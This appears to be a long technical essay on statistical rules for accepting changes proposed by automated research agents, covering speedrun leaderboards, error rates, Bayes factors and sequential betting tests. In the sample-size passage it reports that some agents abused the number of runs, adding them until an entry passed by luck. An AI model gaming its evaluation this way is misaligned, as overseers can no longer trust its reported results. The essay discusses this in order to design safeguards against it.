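Runpod, which supplied the contest's computing power, advised in *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* that averaging three runs is typically enough. Under the strict wording, this is true only for entries that beat the record by about 0.011 nats or more, which is over twice the official minimum of 0.005 nats. An entry whose true gain is exactly the minimum would pass 1% of the time, however many runs it had.

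That strictness suits a public leaderboard, where a false record misleads everyone who builds on it. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that it had been a record when submitted. For a private search, it usually makes more sense to test whether the gain is above zero and separately require the measured average to reach the minimum. A change whose true gain equals the minimum then passes about half the time, provided there are enough runs to make the test against zero the easier requirement to meet.

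### The speedrun: a fixed bar

Keller Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun ranks entries by how quickly they train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s to a validation loss of 3.28 nats. The project's rules, described in *modded nanogpt*, require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is at most 3.28.

The bar is an exact number, so only the candidate's runs contribute noise. The standard error is therefore σ/√*n* instead of σ√(2/*n*), and the average has to beat 3.28 by *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs and *t* is the 1% point of Student's distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

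The speedrun also has an optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Participants may change only the optimizer (the method that updates the weights) and related settings. The rule there uses a fixed constant instead of the measured standard deviation:

(3.28 − average loss) × √*n* ≥ 0.004

| Runs | Margin below 3.28 in the main speedrun, if *s* = 0.0014 | Margin on the optimizer track |
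|---|---|---|
| 1 | No test possible | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.0056 | 0.0023 |
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |

The value 0.004 is partly an inference. Prime Intellect required the average of eight runs to be below 3.27859, a margin of 0.00141, which is 0.004/√8. It describes its rule as close to the track's own. *Leaderboard*, a file in which a group of agents logs its attempts on the track, has a stricter constant and requires a single run to score below 3.275, a margin of 0.005.

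The track's accepted results fit a constant of 0.004 better than 0.005. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports an average of 3.27866 over the ten public runs of the tuned baseline, which uses the Muon optimizer and trains for 3,250 steps. Multiplying the margin by √10 gives 0.0042. The track accepted this entry, though it would have failed with a constant of 0.005. The organizers may have relaxed the rule after the agents copied it, or the copy may be wrong.

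The copy's rule for several runs is certainly wrong. It requires (3.28 − average)/√*n* to be less than 0.005, so an average of 3.30, which is too high, would pass. The formula should multiply by √*n*, and the inequality should be reversed. Anyone who gives an agent a written rule can catch such errors by first testing the rule on one result that should pass and one that should fail.

The number of runs can decide whether an entry passes. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the same Muon baseline needed 3,290 steps instead of 3,250. A different set of runs may explain part of the difference, but the rule alone could account for it. An average of 3.27866 passes with ten runs, where the limit is 3.27874, but fails with eight, where the limit is 3.27859.

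A fixed constant is easy to apply and works even for a single run, but it assumes that σ is known and the same for every entry. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand, which implies a σ of about 0.0013. If a candidate had a σ of 0.0023 and a true average of exactly 3.28, it would pass about one time in 24. The main speedrun's rule adapts to noisy candidates but is very hard to pass with three runs.

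Both rules also let a participant make up for a smaller margin with more runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) lists one agent's entry with 31 runs and a margin of 0.00439, and another's with eight runs and 0.00446. These figures have probably already been multiplied by √*n*, in which case the averages were only 0.0008 and 0.0016 below the bar. Adding runs is legitimate if the participant chooses the number in advance, but an agent that keeps adding them until it passes has many chances to pass by luck. After some agents abused the number of samples, Prime Intellect fixed it at eight, with seeds that the agents could not change.

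Without a margin, luck directly affects the score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) also tests agents on this track, and its evaluator stops a run as soon as the loss reaches 3.28. A lucky run reaches that loss earlier and so gets a better step count.

### When two times are a tie

Rankings in speed contests are noisy, whatever quality test the entries must pass. vineeth98 set up a small speedrun for LoRA, a low-compute way to fine-tune a model by training a few added weights. Participants must bring a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 57% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using one GPU. The organizer reruns every record three times with fresh seeds and publishes the average time.

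A single slow run can distort an average of three. In a second contest on another task, two baseline runs took about 525 seconds, while a third took 953 because of slow storage. The organizer added a rule to drop and repeat any run that took more than 1.5 times the median. A commenter pointed out that two slow runs in three would move the median, and that removing only slow runs biases the times downward. The organizer then went back to the plain average and loaded the files before starting the clock, so that slow storage no longer affected the times.

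Ordinary variation of 2 to 5% remained. The commenter calculated how far apart two records have to be before the difference means anything. If *s* is the standard deviation of one run and each record is an average of three, the standard error of the difference is:

*s* × √(1/3 + 1/3) = *s* × √(2/3)

When *s* is 5%, this is about 4%, or roughly 20 seconds out of 525. The commenter proposed treating any two entries within 20 seconds of each other as tied.

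That band is only one standard error, which is too narrow for an acceptance threshold. The measured times of two equally fast programs would differ by more than this in about a third of comparisons. At the 1% level used above, the new program would have to measure faster by 2.33 standard errors, or about 50 seconds. If *s* is 2% instead, the figure falls to 20 seconds. The organizer had not measured which value is right. The 2 to 5% could also be a range instead of a standard deviation, which would make the band about half as wide.

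None of this affects the large gains. The first task's record fell from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds in three days, and no plausible noise could explain that. Ties become common later, when the remaining gains are small. A leaderboard can give tied entries the same rank, but someone maintaining a program has to choose one, and should keep the incumbent because that requires no work.

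### One record and three comparisons

A record attempt in the main speedrun in May 2026 shows these rules in practice. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried a couple of dozen changes. They first tested each change with a single run, which eliminated about a third of them. One run is enough to detect a large effect. For example, halving the width of one part of the network raised the loss by 0.04, almost 30 times the noise floor of 0.0014.

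Ideas that survived got eight runs. The team thought this was enough to reject bad ideas confidently, but not to detect effects smaller than about one σ. By the formula, however, with eight runs of each version, a true gain of one σ passes a 1% test only 37% of the time, so some of the rejected ideas may have been small improvements.

The successful change modified the attention layers, in which each token collects information from earlier ones. It removed the part of each layer's output that merely repeats what the token already contains. In a first version that always removed all of it, every seed scored slightly above 3.28. The team then added a gate for each part of the layer, a learned number that controls how much to remove, and extended the change to six layers. This lowered the loss enough to allow a shorter training schedule, which they cut from 1,440 steps to 1,410. The final comparison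 used ten runs of each version:

| Version | Steps | Time in seconds | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1,440 | 80.400 ± 0.105 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Incumbent, shortened | 1,410 | 78.760 ± 0.046 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| Gated attention | 1,410 | 79.846 ± 0.206 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations of single runs. The speedrun's rule compares the new version's loss with 3.28. The margin is 0.00135, and the standard error is 0.00105/√10 ≈ 0.00033. This gives *t* ≈ 4.1 and p ≈ 0.0014, which is below the limit of 0.01.

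The post's summary correctly applies this p-value to the comparison with the 3.28 bar, but the results section applies the same p ≈ 0.0014 to the improvement over the incumbent. That improvement is only 0.00076. Both versions contribute noise to this comparison, so the standard error is √(0.00145² + 0.00105²)/√10, or 0.00057. This gives *t* ≈ 1.3 and p ≈ 0.10, which is too weak to show that the new version has a lower loss.

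The mistake does not affect the record, because the contest never required a lower loss than the incumbent's, but it could easily matter elsewhere. An agent with the rule "accept if p < 0.01" would accept this change as an improvement in loss if it tested against 3.28, and reject it if it tested against the incumbent. A usable rule therefore has to include its null hypothesis, for example "the average loss is 3.28 or higher" or "the candidate is no faster than the incumbent".

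The new version is clearly faster, by 0.554 seconds with a standard error of 0.073 (*t* ≈ 7.6). On a second machine with H100s, the GPUs the contest uses, the gain was 0.685 seconds.

A participant with one lucky run could still cut steps and claim a speed-up without a real improvement. In the shortened incumbent, removing 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375, so one σ of loss corresponds to about 11 steps, or 0.6 seconds, which is as much as the whole record gained. The test against 3.28 is there to prevent such false claims. With ten runs of each version, the new version's true loss is unlikely to be more than 0.0002 above the incumbent's (the one-sided 95% limit), which corresponds to only 0.1 seconds.

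Comparison with the shortened incumbent also provides the best evidence that the gates work. At the same 1,410 steps, the gates lower the loss by 0.0045, or about ten standard errors. They also add 1.09 seconds of computation, two thirds of the time the shorter schedule saved.

*Hybrid Momentum Methods* shows why such a control is useful. Its optimizer, HyMUON, averaged 3.27832 over eight runs of 3,200 steps on the optimizer track, which passes the 0.004 rule because the margin times √8 is 0.0048. The paper compares this with Muon's 3.27866 at 3,250 steps and concludes that HyMUON reaches a comparable loss in 50 fewer steps, a saving of 1.5%. With a σ of 0.0013, the losses differ by about half a standard error, so it is fair to call them comparable. But the saving in steps also depends on Muon's loss at 3,200 steps. If that were only slightly higher, much of the 50-step advantage could be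 noise.

A real gain can still be too small to justify adopting a change. By the earlier estimate, a change has to save at least 0.4 seconds to be worth maintaining, and the gated attention change meets that minimum with a measured saving of 0.554 seconds. If the rule were written as in Parameter Golf, the test would have to rule out any true gain below 0.4 seconds. The change would then fail, because its measured saving is only 2.1 standard errors above the minimum, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

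## Justifying the error rate from costs and base rates

The sample-size calculations assumed an error rate α of 1%. No single α suits every project, because teams differ in how often their agent's proposals work and in how much they lose by accepting a useless one. A team has to estimate both to justify its α.

### The share of accepted gains that are real

Let π, the base rate, be the share of an agent's proposals that bring a true improvement. If π is 3%, then 30 of every 1,000 proposals work and 970 don't. A test with 80% power accepts 24 of the 30. At α = 0.05 it also accepts 5% of the 970, or 48.5. Only 24 of the 72.5 accepted changes are real, or 33%, even though the test accepts just one useless change in twenty. In general:

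share real = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

| π | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 62% | 89% |
| 3% | 33% | 71% | 83% | 96% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 18% | 78% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The 3% row roughly matches autoresearch's 20 kept changes in 700 experiments, which is only a crude proxy for π.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses an equivalent formula to argue that most claimed findings in many fields are wrong. In one example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten are truly linked. With 60% power and α = 0.05, a variant that passes the test has only a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

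The table assumes that power stays at 80%, which takes more runs as α falls. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 takes almost 90% more runs, and lowering it to 0.001 takes 2.5 times as many. If the team adds no runs, power drops to 46% at 0.005 and 27% at 0.001. At π = 3%, the share of accepted gains that are real still rises, to 74% and 89%, but the test finds only 14 or 8 of the 30 good changes instead of 24.

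Repeating the test also raises the share of accepted changes that are real gains. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed this for published research in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If a change has to pass two independent tests, each at α = 0.05, the share at π = 3% rises from 33% to 89%, and 19 of the 30 good changes pass both.

Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the proportion of negative results that researchers report as positive. In an agent's log, a faulty measurement could have this effect. Suppose it lets through 1% of the changes the test would have rejected. At π = 3%, real gains then make up 62% of accepted changes at α = 0.005 and 69% at α = 0.001, and lowering α further cannot raise the share above about 71%. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*,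 object that his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence, which makes his conclusion partly circular. Someone running an agent can avoid some of this guesswork by submitting edits known to do nothing and counting how many pass.

### Estimating π from a log

The share of changes that an agent accepts is not π, because it includes false acceptances and leaves out missed gains. If *A* is the share accepted, then *A* = π × power + (1 − π) × α, and solving for π gives:

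π = (*A* − α) / (power − α)

Suppose an agent tests 500 changes at α = 0.01 with 80% power and accepts 20. The acceptance rate *A* is then 4%, and the estimated base rate π is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 3.8%. About 15 of the 20 accepted changes should be real. The estimate of π is imprecise, since chance variation alone in the number accepted gives it a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 6.5%.

The formula requires the test's real power, which can differ greatly from its planned power. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a brain-scan analysis agent that carried out 289 analysis plans and withheld 74% of the resulting claims. On holdout data, 25% of the claims it had confirmed passed the full standard again, compared with 3% of those it had withheld. In total, about 9% of the plans passed on the holdout. If none of these passes were due to chance, π would be about 11% if the power was 80%, and about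 22% if it was 40%.

One way to measure power is to plant changes known to work. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, did this in simulated searches for trading strategies. At first, the acceptance criteria rejected every planted signal, even very strong ones, because movements of the whole market hid each strategy's own performance. Without the planted signals, the search would have seemed to produce no good ideas. In a training loop, a team could remove a confirmed improvement from the incumbent and count how often the test accepts it when it is added back.

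A log kept under the greedy rule is harder to use, because the chance of a false acceptance changes as the best score improves. Garry's List reproduces a chart of another autoresearch run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%. By the theory of records, luck alone would produce about four improvements in 83 tries and six in 700. Subtracting these leaves about 13% of changes in the short run and 2% in the long one. The easiest gains probably come early, so a π estimated on the first night is likely to be too high for later nights.

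Misestimating π can greatly change the share of accepted gains that are real. A team that believes π is 10% and chooses α = 0.005 expects 95% of its accepted gains to be real, but if π is actually 1%, only 62% will be. When π is small, halving it requires halving α to keep the same share of real gains.

### What each mistake costs

Whether a share of 83% is good enough depends on the cost of mistakes. Let C<sub>false</sub> be the cost of a false acceptance, C<sub>missed</sub> the cost of a missed gain, and *p* the probability that a particular change is real, given its test result. Accepting the change has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C<sub>false</sub>, while rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × C<sub>missed</sub>. Accepting is therefore cheaper if:

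*p* > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>missed</sub>)

In the earlier example, the change costs $1,200 and the team spends $1 million a year on training. A 0.5% speed-up would save $5,000 in a year, so missing it would lose the team $3,800 after subtracting the cost of the change. The team should accept the change if the gain is at least 24% likely to be real (1,200/5,000). A 0.15% speed-up would save only $1,500, so it would have to be at least 80% likely to be real (1,200/1,500).

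If a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a missed gain, *p* has to exceed 90%. How much evidence this takes depends on π, and the calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed result if the change is real, divided by its probability if the change is useless. At π = 3%, the odds before the test that the change is real are 3 to 97. Raising the probability to 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, requires a Bayes factor of 9 × 97/3, or about 290.

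To turn this into an α, we have to decide whether the 90% applies to the accepted changes as a group or to each one. If we know only that a change passed, the Bayes factor is power/α (Pauker 2005, *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*). With 80% power, a factor of 290 corresponds to α = 0.0028, and 90% of the accepted changes will be real. But that 90% is an average over strong and marginal results. A change that only just passes has a Bayes factor of about 33, which makes it about 51% likely to be real.

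The cost rule applies to each change, including those that only just pass the cut-off. If noise is normally distributed, a measured gain of *z* standard errors has a Bayes factor of e^(*zθ* − *θ*²/2), where *θ* is the size of real gains in standard errors. In a test with 80% power, the Bayes factor at the cut-off is 290 when the cut-off is 3.47 standard errors, or p = 0.00026. That p-value is about a tenth of the α at which 90% of accepted changes are real.

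### Three decisions

The cost ratios below are illustrative. The last two columns assume that π is 3%, σ is known, the test has 80% power and every real gain equals σ.

| Decision | C<sub>false</sub> : C<sub>missed</sub> | Probability required | Bayes factor at π = 3% | Bayes factor at π = 10% | One-sided p cut-off | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible tuning change | 1 : 4 | 20% | 8 | 2.3 | 0.014 | 19 |
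| Change on which later work builds | 9 : 1 | 90% | 290 | 81 | 0.00026 | 38 |
| Published claim | 99 : 1 | 99% | 3,200 | 890 | 0.00002 | 49 |

A new learning rate is easy to undo and adds no code to maintain, so a false acceptance does little harm, but the team still needs fairly good evidence because most proposals fail. The greedy rule would be too lenient here because it accepts half of all useless changes in a fresh comparison of single runs, so a pass has a Bayes factor of at most 2. At π = 3%, that would be enough only if missing a gain were at least 16 times as harmful as a false acceptance.

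Accepting a useless change does more harm when later work builds on it. If the agent redesigns the network, spends a week tuning the new design, and then discovers that the redesign was useless, it may have to repeat the week's work. Missing a gain does less harm because the agent can propose it again.

A false published claim can waste the time of people who have no access to the log. Rejecting a true claim often only delays the team while it does more runs. Earlier tests also count as evidence, provided the new runs are fresh. A change that is already 90% likely to be real needs a further Bayes factor of only 11 to reach 99%.

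The published claim requires a Bayes factor about 400 times as large as the tuning change does, but only 2.6 times as many runs. A strict threshold is therefore often practical when real gains are at least σ. For gains of σ/10, the same three decisions would take about 1,900, 3,700 and 4,900 runs of each version.

### Fixed or justified thresholds

Researchers have argued over whether to choose α case by case or agree on a stricter default. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They calculated that a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4. They put the odds that an effect tested in psychology is real at about 1 to 10. A result at p = 0.05 would then be about three times as likely to be false as true. At p = 0.005, the Bayes factor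 is about 14 to 26.

They also cite replication projects. In psychology, 50% of the findings with p below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, though based on only 16 studies. A two-sided test needs about 70% more data to keep 80% power at the 0.005 threshold than at 0.05, but they expect the stricter threshold to save resources by preventing follow-up work on false findings.

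Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agree that 0.05 is a poor universal standard but consider 0.005 equally arbitrary. They recount the psychology replications as 23 of 47 against 11 of 45 (p = 0.015), which is only "suggestive" by the proposal's own standard. Some of the difference may come from researchers who adjusted their analyses until p fell just below 0.05. The larger studies needed at 0.005 would leave less money for replications and for studies of groups that are hard to recruit.

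They also question the base rate. The odds of 1 to 10 came from an analysis of 73 psychology studies, and it is unclear whether such odds should describe a single researcher, a discipline or all of science. They want researchers to choose α before collecting data and to explain the choice, ideally by weighing costs and benefits. The best α could then be above or below 0.05.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Benjamin and colleagues accept that α should depend on the prior odds, the number of hypotheses and the relative cost of errors. They want a common default for fields with similar odds, as a standard of evidence and not a rule for policy decisions. Keeping or rejecting a code change is closer to a policy decision, so their proposal applies most directly to published claims.

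Lakens and colleagues have the better case for automated research. When π = 3%, a result at exactly p = 0.005 would be only about 30 to 45% likely to be real, by Benjamin and colleagues' own Bayes factors. That is enough for the reversible change above but not for the other two decisions. The objection about base rates is also weaker here, because the proposals from one agent working on one program form a fairly clear group of cases, and the agent's log records how often they pass.

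An agent that chooses α after seeing the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them, so α and its justification belong in a file that the agent can't edit. In a public contest such as Parameter Golf, the same fixed threshold for every entrant works better, because entrants have different costs and each wants to win.

### When many small tests are better

Strict testing also uses more runs per idea, which leaves fewer for other ideas, and the rule above doesn't account for this. At α = 0.01 and 80% power, 80 candidate runs and 80 incumbent runs can test four ideas for gains of one σ. The same runs can test 80 ideas with one candidate run each, but only for gains of at least 4.5σ. Testing 80 ideas is better if a few of them are worth far more than the rest.

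Azevedo, Deng and colleagues worked out when this is true in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). An A/B test compares two versions of a product on random groups of users, and the number of users *n* corresponds to the number of runs. In their model, a firm divides a fixed number of users among its ideas and adopts every idea whose expected value is positive after the test.

Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that large true gains of size δ become rarer in proportion to δ^−(*a*+1), where a small *a* means a fat tail, with more very large gains. A firm that adopts only ideas measuring at least five standard errors will catch nearly all true gains above seven standard errors, or 7σ/√*n*. The value of these gains is proportional to:

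∫ δ × δ^−(*a*+1) dδ, from 7σ/√*n* to infinity, which is proportional to *n*^((*a*−1)/2)

Doubling the users in a test multiplies its value by 1.4 if *a* is 2 and by four if *a* is 5. Testing a second idea with the same number of users doubles the total value, so many small tests are better when *a* is below 3 and a few large tests are better when it is above 3.

The draft estimates *a* from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The estimate was 1.15 for the main measure of search success, but about 4 for two measures of long-term use. Small tests would therefore suit the first measure and large tests the other two. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to other settings.

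Small tests don't justify a weak standard of evidence. In the model, the cut-off, measured in standard errors, rises as tests get smaller, because more of the apparent gains are due to luck. The firm can test on fewer users because it gives up on finding small gains.

A lenient cut-off makes sense when false acceptances do little harm. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculate that if effects have a fat-tailed distribution like Bing's and adoption costs nothing, a firm should adopt any idea with a one-sided p below 0.32. If adopting an idea costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the cut-off falls to 0.0085. At five times that cost, it is about 0.00015.

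Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found a similar pattern at Netflix without assuming a fat tail. With no costs, the best cut-off was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. A cut-off of 0.05 was best only if adopting an idea cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers, or if the firm weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. They calculate that a p < 0.05 rule can lose nearly 80% of the possible returns, although their formula uses 1.96 standard errors, a one-sided cut-off of 0.025. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) also found 0.05 far from optimal for changes to Amazon's supply chain.

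These cut-offs are so high partly because the models treat true effects as varying continuously around a value near zero, rather than dividing changes into real and useless ones. Adopting a change that is very slightly harmful makes almost no difference. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines the same issue in Ioannidis's model, in which every hypothesis is either true or false.

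These firms' models treat ideas as independent and add up their gains, but an autoresearch agent builds each change on the ones it has already accepted, including any it accepted by mistake. Lenient thresholds suit a first screening of many independent ideas, especially if the changes are easy to undo and the team will retest those that pass. Strict thresholds are better when the agent keeps building on what it accepts, or when each change adds code to maintain.

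Zheng's simulations show that strict acceptance criteria can miss real signals. Each search had 40 candidates, five of them with a planted signal. When the signals were weak, choosing the candidate with the best score led to a false choice in 24 to 59% of searches. The strict criteria accepted a candidate in only 2 to 5% of searches, and at the weakest signal 40% of those acceptances were false. With a fairly strong signal, choosing the best score was right 99% of the time, but the strict criteria accepted nothing in 40% of searches.

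Adding ideas can also help more than tightening checks. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, ran 100 trials on each of two problems, putting the same proposals from a small language model through three increasingly strict checks. Stricter checks did not increase the model's advantage over random proposals. Adding the random proposals to the pool improved the results on one problem, factory scheduling. This is weak evidence for a lenient α, because the checks tested constraints rather than statistical noise and the researchers had not planned the analysis of the combined pool.

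The case for many small tests also depends on the largest gains being real. Azevedo and colleagues removed every Bing experiment that showed signs of technical problems, because a few faulty results can make a thin-tailed distribution of gains look fat-tailed. An agent that can rewrite code may produce faulty results too, so a team should check the largest gains in its log before using them to justify smaller tests.

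## Accepting or rejecting changes while the agent is still searching

An agent may accept a change that makes the program no better, or record a score that overstates the program's performance. Later candidates build on that program and have to beat that score, so either error affects every later decision until someone corrects it.

### How one error leads to others

The greedy rule accepts harmful edits as well as useless ones. An edit that makes the program worse by one standard error of the comparison still measures better than the incumbent 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that, in those cases, the measurement overstates the edit's effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. The log therefore shows an average gain of about half a standard error for an edit that made the program worse by one standard error.

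*Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that kept accepting changes after the real gains had run out. The loop improved an agent on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory in chat assistants, and accepted any change with a gain above zero on held-out questions. In one run, the gain per accepted change peaked at nine percentage points with the third change and then declined. By the end, a change could pass by correcting seven answers and spoiling six. A change that affected 13 answers, and was equally likely to correct or spoil each one, would pass half the time. Each accepted change also made the prompt longer.

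A lucky recorded score causes the opposite problem, because it makes real gains look like failures. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, had agents train and test robot controllers in simulation. In the second round, a controller succeeded in 63% of 100 episodes (attempts at a task) and became the incumbent. Over 1,200 episodes, its success rate was only 56.5%. The loop required a gain of eight points, so the next controller had to score 71%. A controller that was truly eight points better would have reached that score about 10% of the time. If the incumbent's recorded score had been accurate, the better controller would have passed about half the time. The lucky score probably did little harm here, because the later candidates scored only 47 to 55% and would have failed anyway.

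*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found similar inflation in an evolutionary search for code-writing pipelines. The search scored each pipeline once, on 25 problems per generation, so solving one extra problem by luck added four points. When the researchers averaged five runs, scores fell by 5 to 7%, and the best pipeline did not come from the search with the highest recorded score.

It is less clear how often an incumbent's lucky score blocks real gains. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, the measured gains of changes that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, while a model without lock-in predicted 9.7. This is consistent with a lucky record score acting as a hidden threshold. But hardly any of the late candidates were clearly better than the incumbent, so the threshold had few real gains to block.

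### Measuring the incumbent again

Rerunning the incumbent with fresh seeds and recording the average of the new runs corrects for a lucky record. The average should exclude the score that got the incumbent accepted, since the agent selected that score for being good. Gao and colleagues report seven improvements starting from their already improved program, but one was a "noise-floor recalibration" of that program, which suggests that only six changed the code.

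However, remeasuring the incumbent before every comparison can make a search more vulnerable to noise. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyzes simple searches that make random changes to a solution and keep the better version. These searches handled noise much better when they never remeasured the old solution. If they remeasure it every round, one unlucky reading can let a worse solution replace the old one.

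The record calculation from the first section shows how large this effect can be. Among 700 useless changes, an agent that compares each one with its best recorded score accepts about six. If it instead compared each change with one fresh run of the incumbent, it would accept about half, or 350. But with the first method, the best recorded score ends up about 3.1σ better than the true average, so a candidate with a true gain of σ would then beat it only about 2% of the time.

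The paper attributes this robustness partly to the search soon finding a solution whose true score matches the mistaken one, since such a solution is usually close by. This may not hold for an agent whose measurement noise is larger than most of the remaining gains. A reasonable compromise is to remeasure each incumbent only once, just after accepting it, using several runs. Four fresh runs reduce the standard error of its recorded score to σ/2. For the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept, this would have taken 80 five-minute runs, or less than seven hours of a two-day search. But an accurate record also removes the hidden threshold, so the loop needs an explicit one.

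### The AutoScientists gate

Gao and colleagues' system, AutoScientists, compares each candidate's score with the incumbent's recorded score and applies one of three rules:

- If the candidate is better by more than 2σ, accept it.
- If it is better by 2σ or less, run it again with a second seed, and accept it only if that run also beats the incumbent.
- If it is no better, reject it.

Rerunning five configurations gave an estimate for σ of about 0.0007 bits per byte. If the incumbent's recorded score is 0.9777, a new score of 0.9760 would therefore pass at once, 0.9770 would need a second run, and 0.9780 would fail.

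Suppose that a change has no effect, the noise is normal and the incumbent's record equals its true average. The first run is more than 2σ better 2.3% of the time, and between 0 and 2σ better 47.7% of the time. In the second case, the rerun beats the incumbent half the time. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore:

2.3% + 47.7% × ½ ≈ 26%

The greedy rule would accept 50%. The next table shows how both rules depend on the incumbent's record.

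| Incumbent's recorded score | Gate accepts a useless change | Gate accepts a true gain of σ | Greedy rule accepts a useless change | Greedy rule accepts a true gain of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ too bad | 73% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Accurate | 26% | 73% | 50% | 84% |
| 1σ too good | 2.6% | 26% | 16% | 50% |
| 2σ too good | 0.05% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 16% |

A rule that requires a single run to win by 0.64σ accepts 26% of useless changes, the same as the gate. But it catches only 64% of true gains of σ, while the gate catches 73% by using a second seed. The gate needs about 1.5 runs per useless candidate and 1.7 per candidate with a gain of σ. Requiring a third winning run in the doubtful range would lower false acceptances to 14%, but it would also lower the share of true gains caught to 64%.

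The second seed doesn't protect against a lucky or unlucky incumbent, because both runs are compared with the same recorded score. The gate can also create a lucky incumbent. A useless change that passes on its first run scores, on average, 2.4σ better than its true mean. If that score is recorded, the next change with a true gain of σ has less than a 1% chance of passing. Changes accepted on one run therefore most need to be measured again.

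By the standards of the previous section, the gate is lenient. If 3% of proposals are real gains of size σ and the record is accurate, only 8% of the changes it accepts will be real gains, compared with 5% under the greedy rule. Gains of about this size seem typical. Gao and colleagues started from their improved program and lowered the loss by 0.0047 in seven steps, an average of 0.0007 each. Most of these steps probably fell in the doubtful range. The system accepted far fewer than 26% of its 93 candidates, so most of the others were probably harmful, or the record was a lucky result. None of the experiments that removed one part of the system removed the gate, so they don't show how much it contributes.

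### PACE: a bet on every question

If the candidate and the incumbent are scored on the same questions, an agent can gather evidence question by question and stop as soon as it has enough. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes such a test for agents that edit their own prompts. It works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give both versions the same question. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore it.
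3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the questions run out first, reject it.

The multipliers correspond to betting half the current wealth on the candidate each time. Eight straight wins are enough to reach the threshold of 20, since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A loss halves the wealth, so a candidate with one loss needs enough wins to multiply the wealth by 40. Nine wins give only 38.4, so it needs 10. With two losses it needs 11 wins, and with three it needs 13.

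The agent can stop the test at any time because the bet is fair when the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. The wealth is then equally likely to grow or shrink by half, so its expected value stays at 1. If the wealth could reach 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game without debt. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, however often the agent checks the result. This bound is Ville's inequality. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the bet is unfavorable and the chance is even smaller.

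An ordinary significance test accepts false gains more often than its nominal rate if the agent checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result. Yu simulated this with equally good controllers, checking after every 100 episodes up to a total of 1,200. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, accepted a false gain in 16.1% of comparisons at a nominal 5% rate. A betting test did so in 0.3%. The betting test detected a true eight-point gain 61% of the time, while another test that allows early stopping detected it 86% of the time with 0.7% false acceptances.

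### Where the bet fails

A test that can stop early needs stronger evidence to accept a change. A test that fixes the number of differing questions at five in advance can accept after five straight wins, because their probability under a fair coin is 1/32, or 3.1%. PACE, which can stop early, needs eight straight wins.

PACE's fixed bet also makes small gains hard to detect. One loss cancels 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions on which the versions differ. At 70%, the wealth takes roughly 40 such questions to reach 20, the threshold for acceptance. At 60%, it tends to shrink, so adding questions doesn't help. In the earlier example of 500 questions, where the candidate won 20 and lost 10, the wealth would end at 3.2, and PACE would reject the candidate unless the wealth had passed 20 earlier. An ordinary test with a fixed number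 of questions gives p = 0.049, which just passes at the 5% level.

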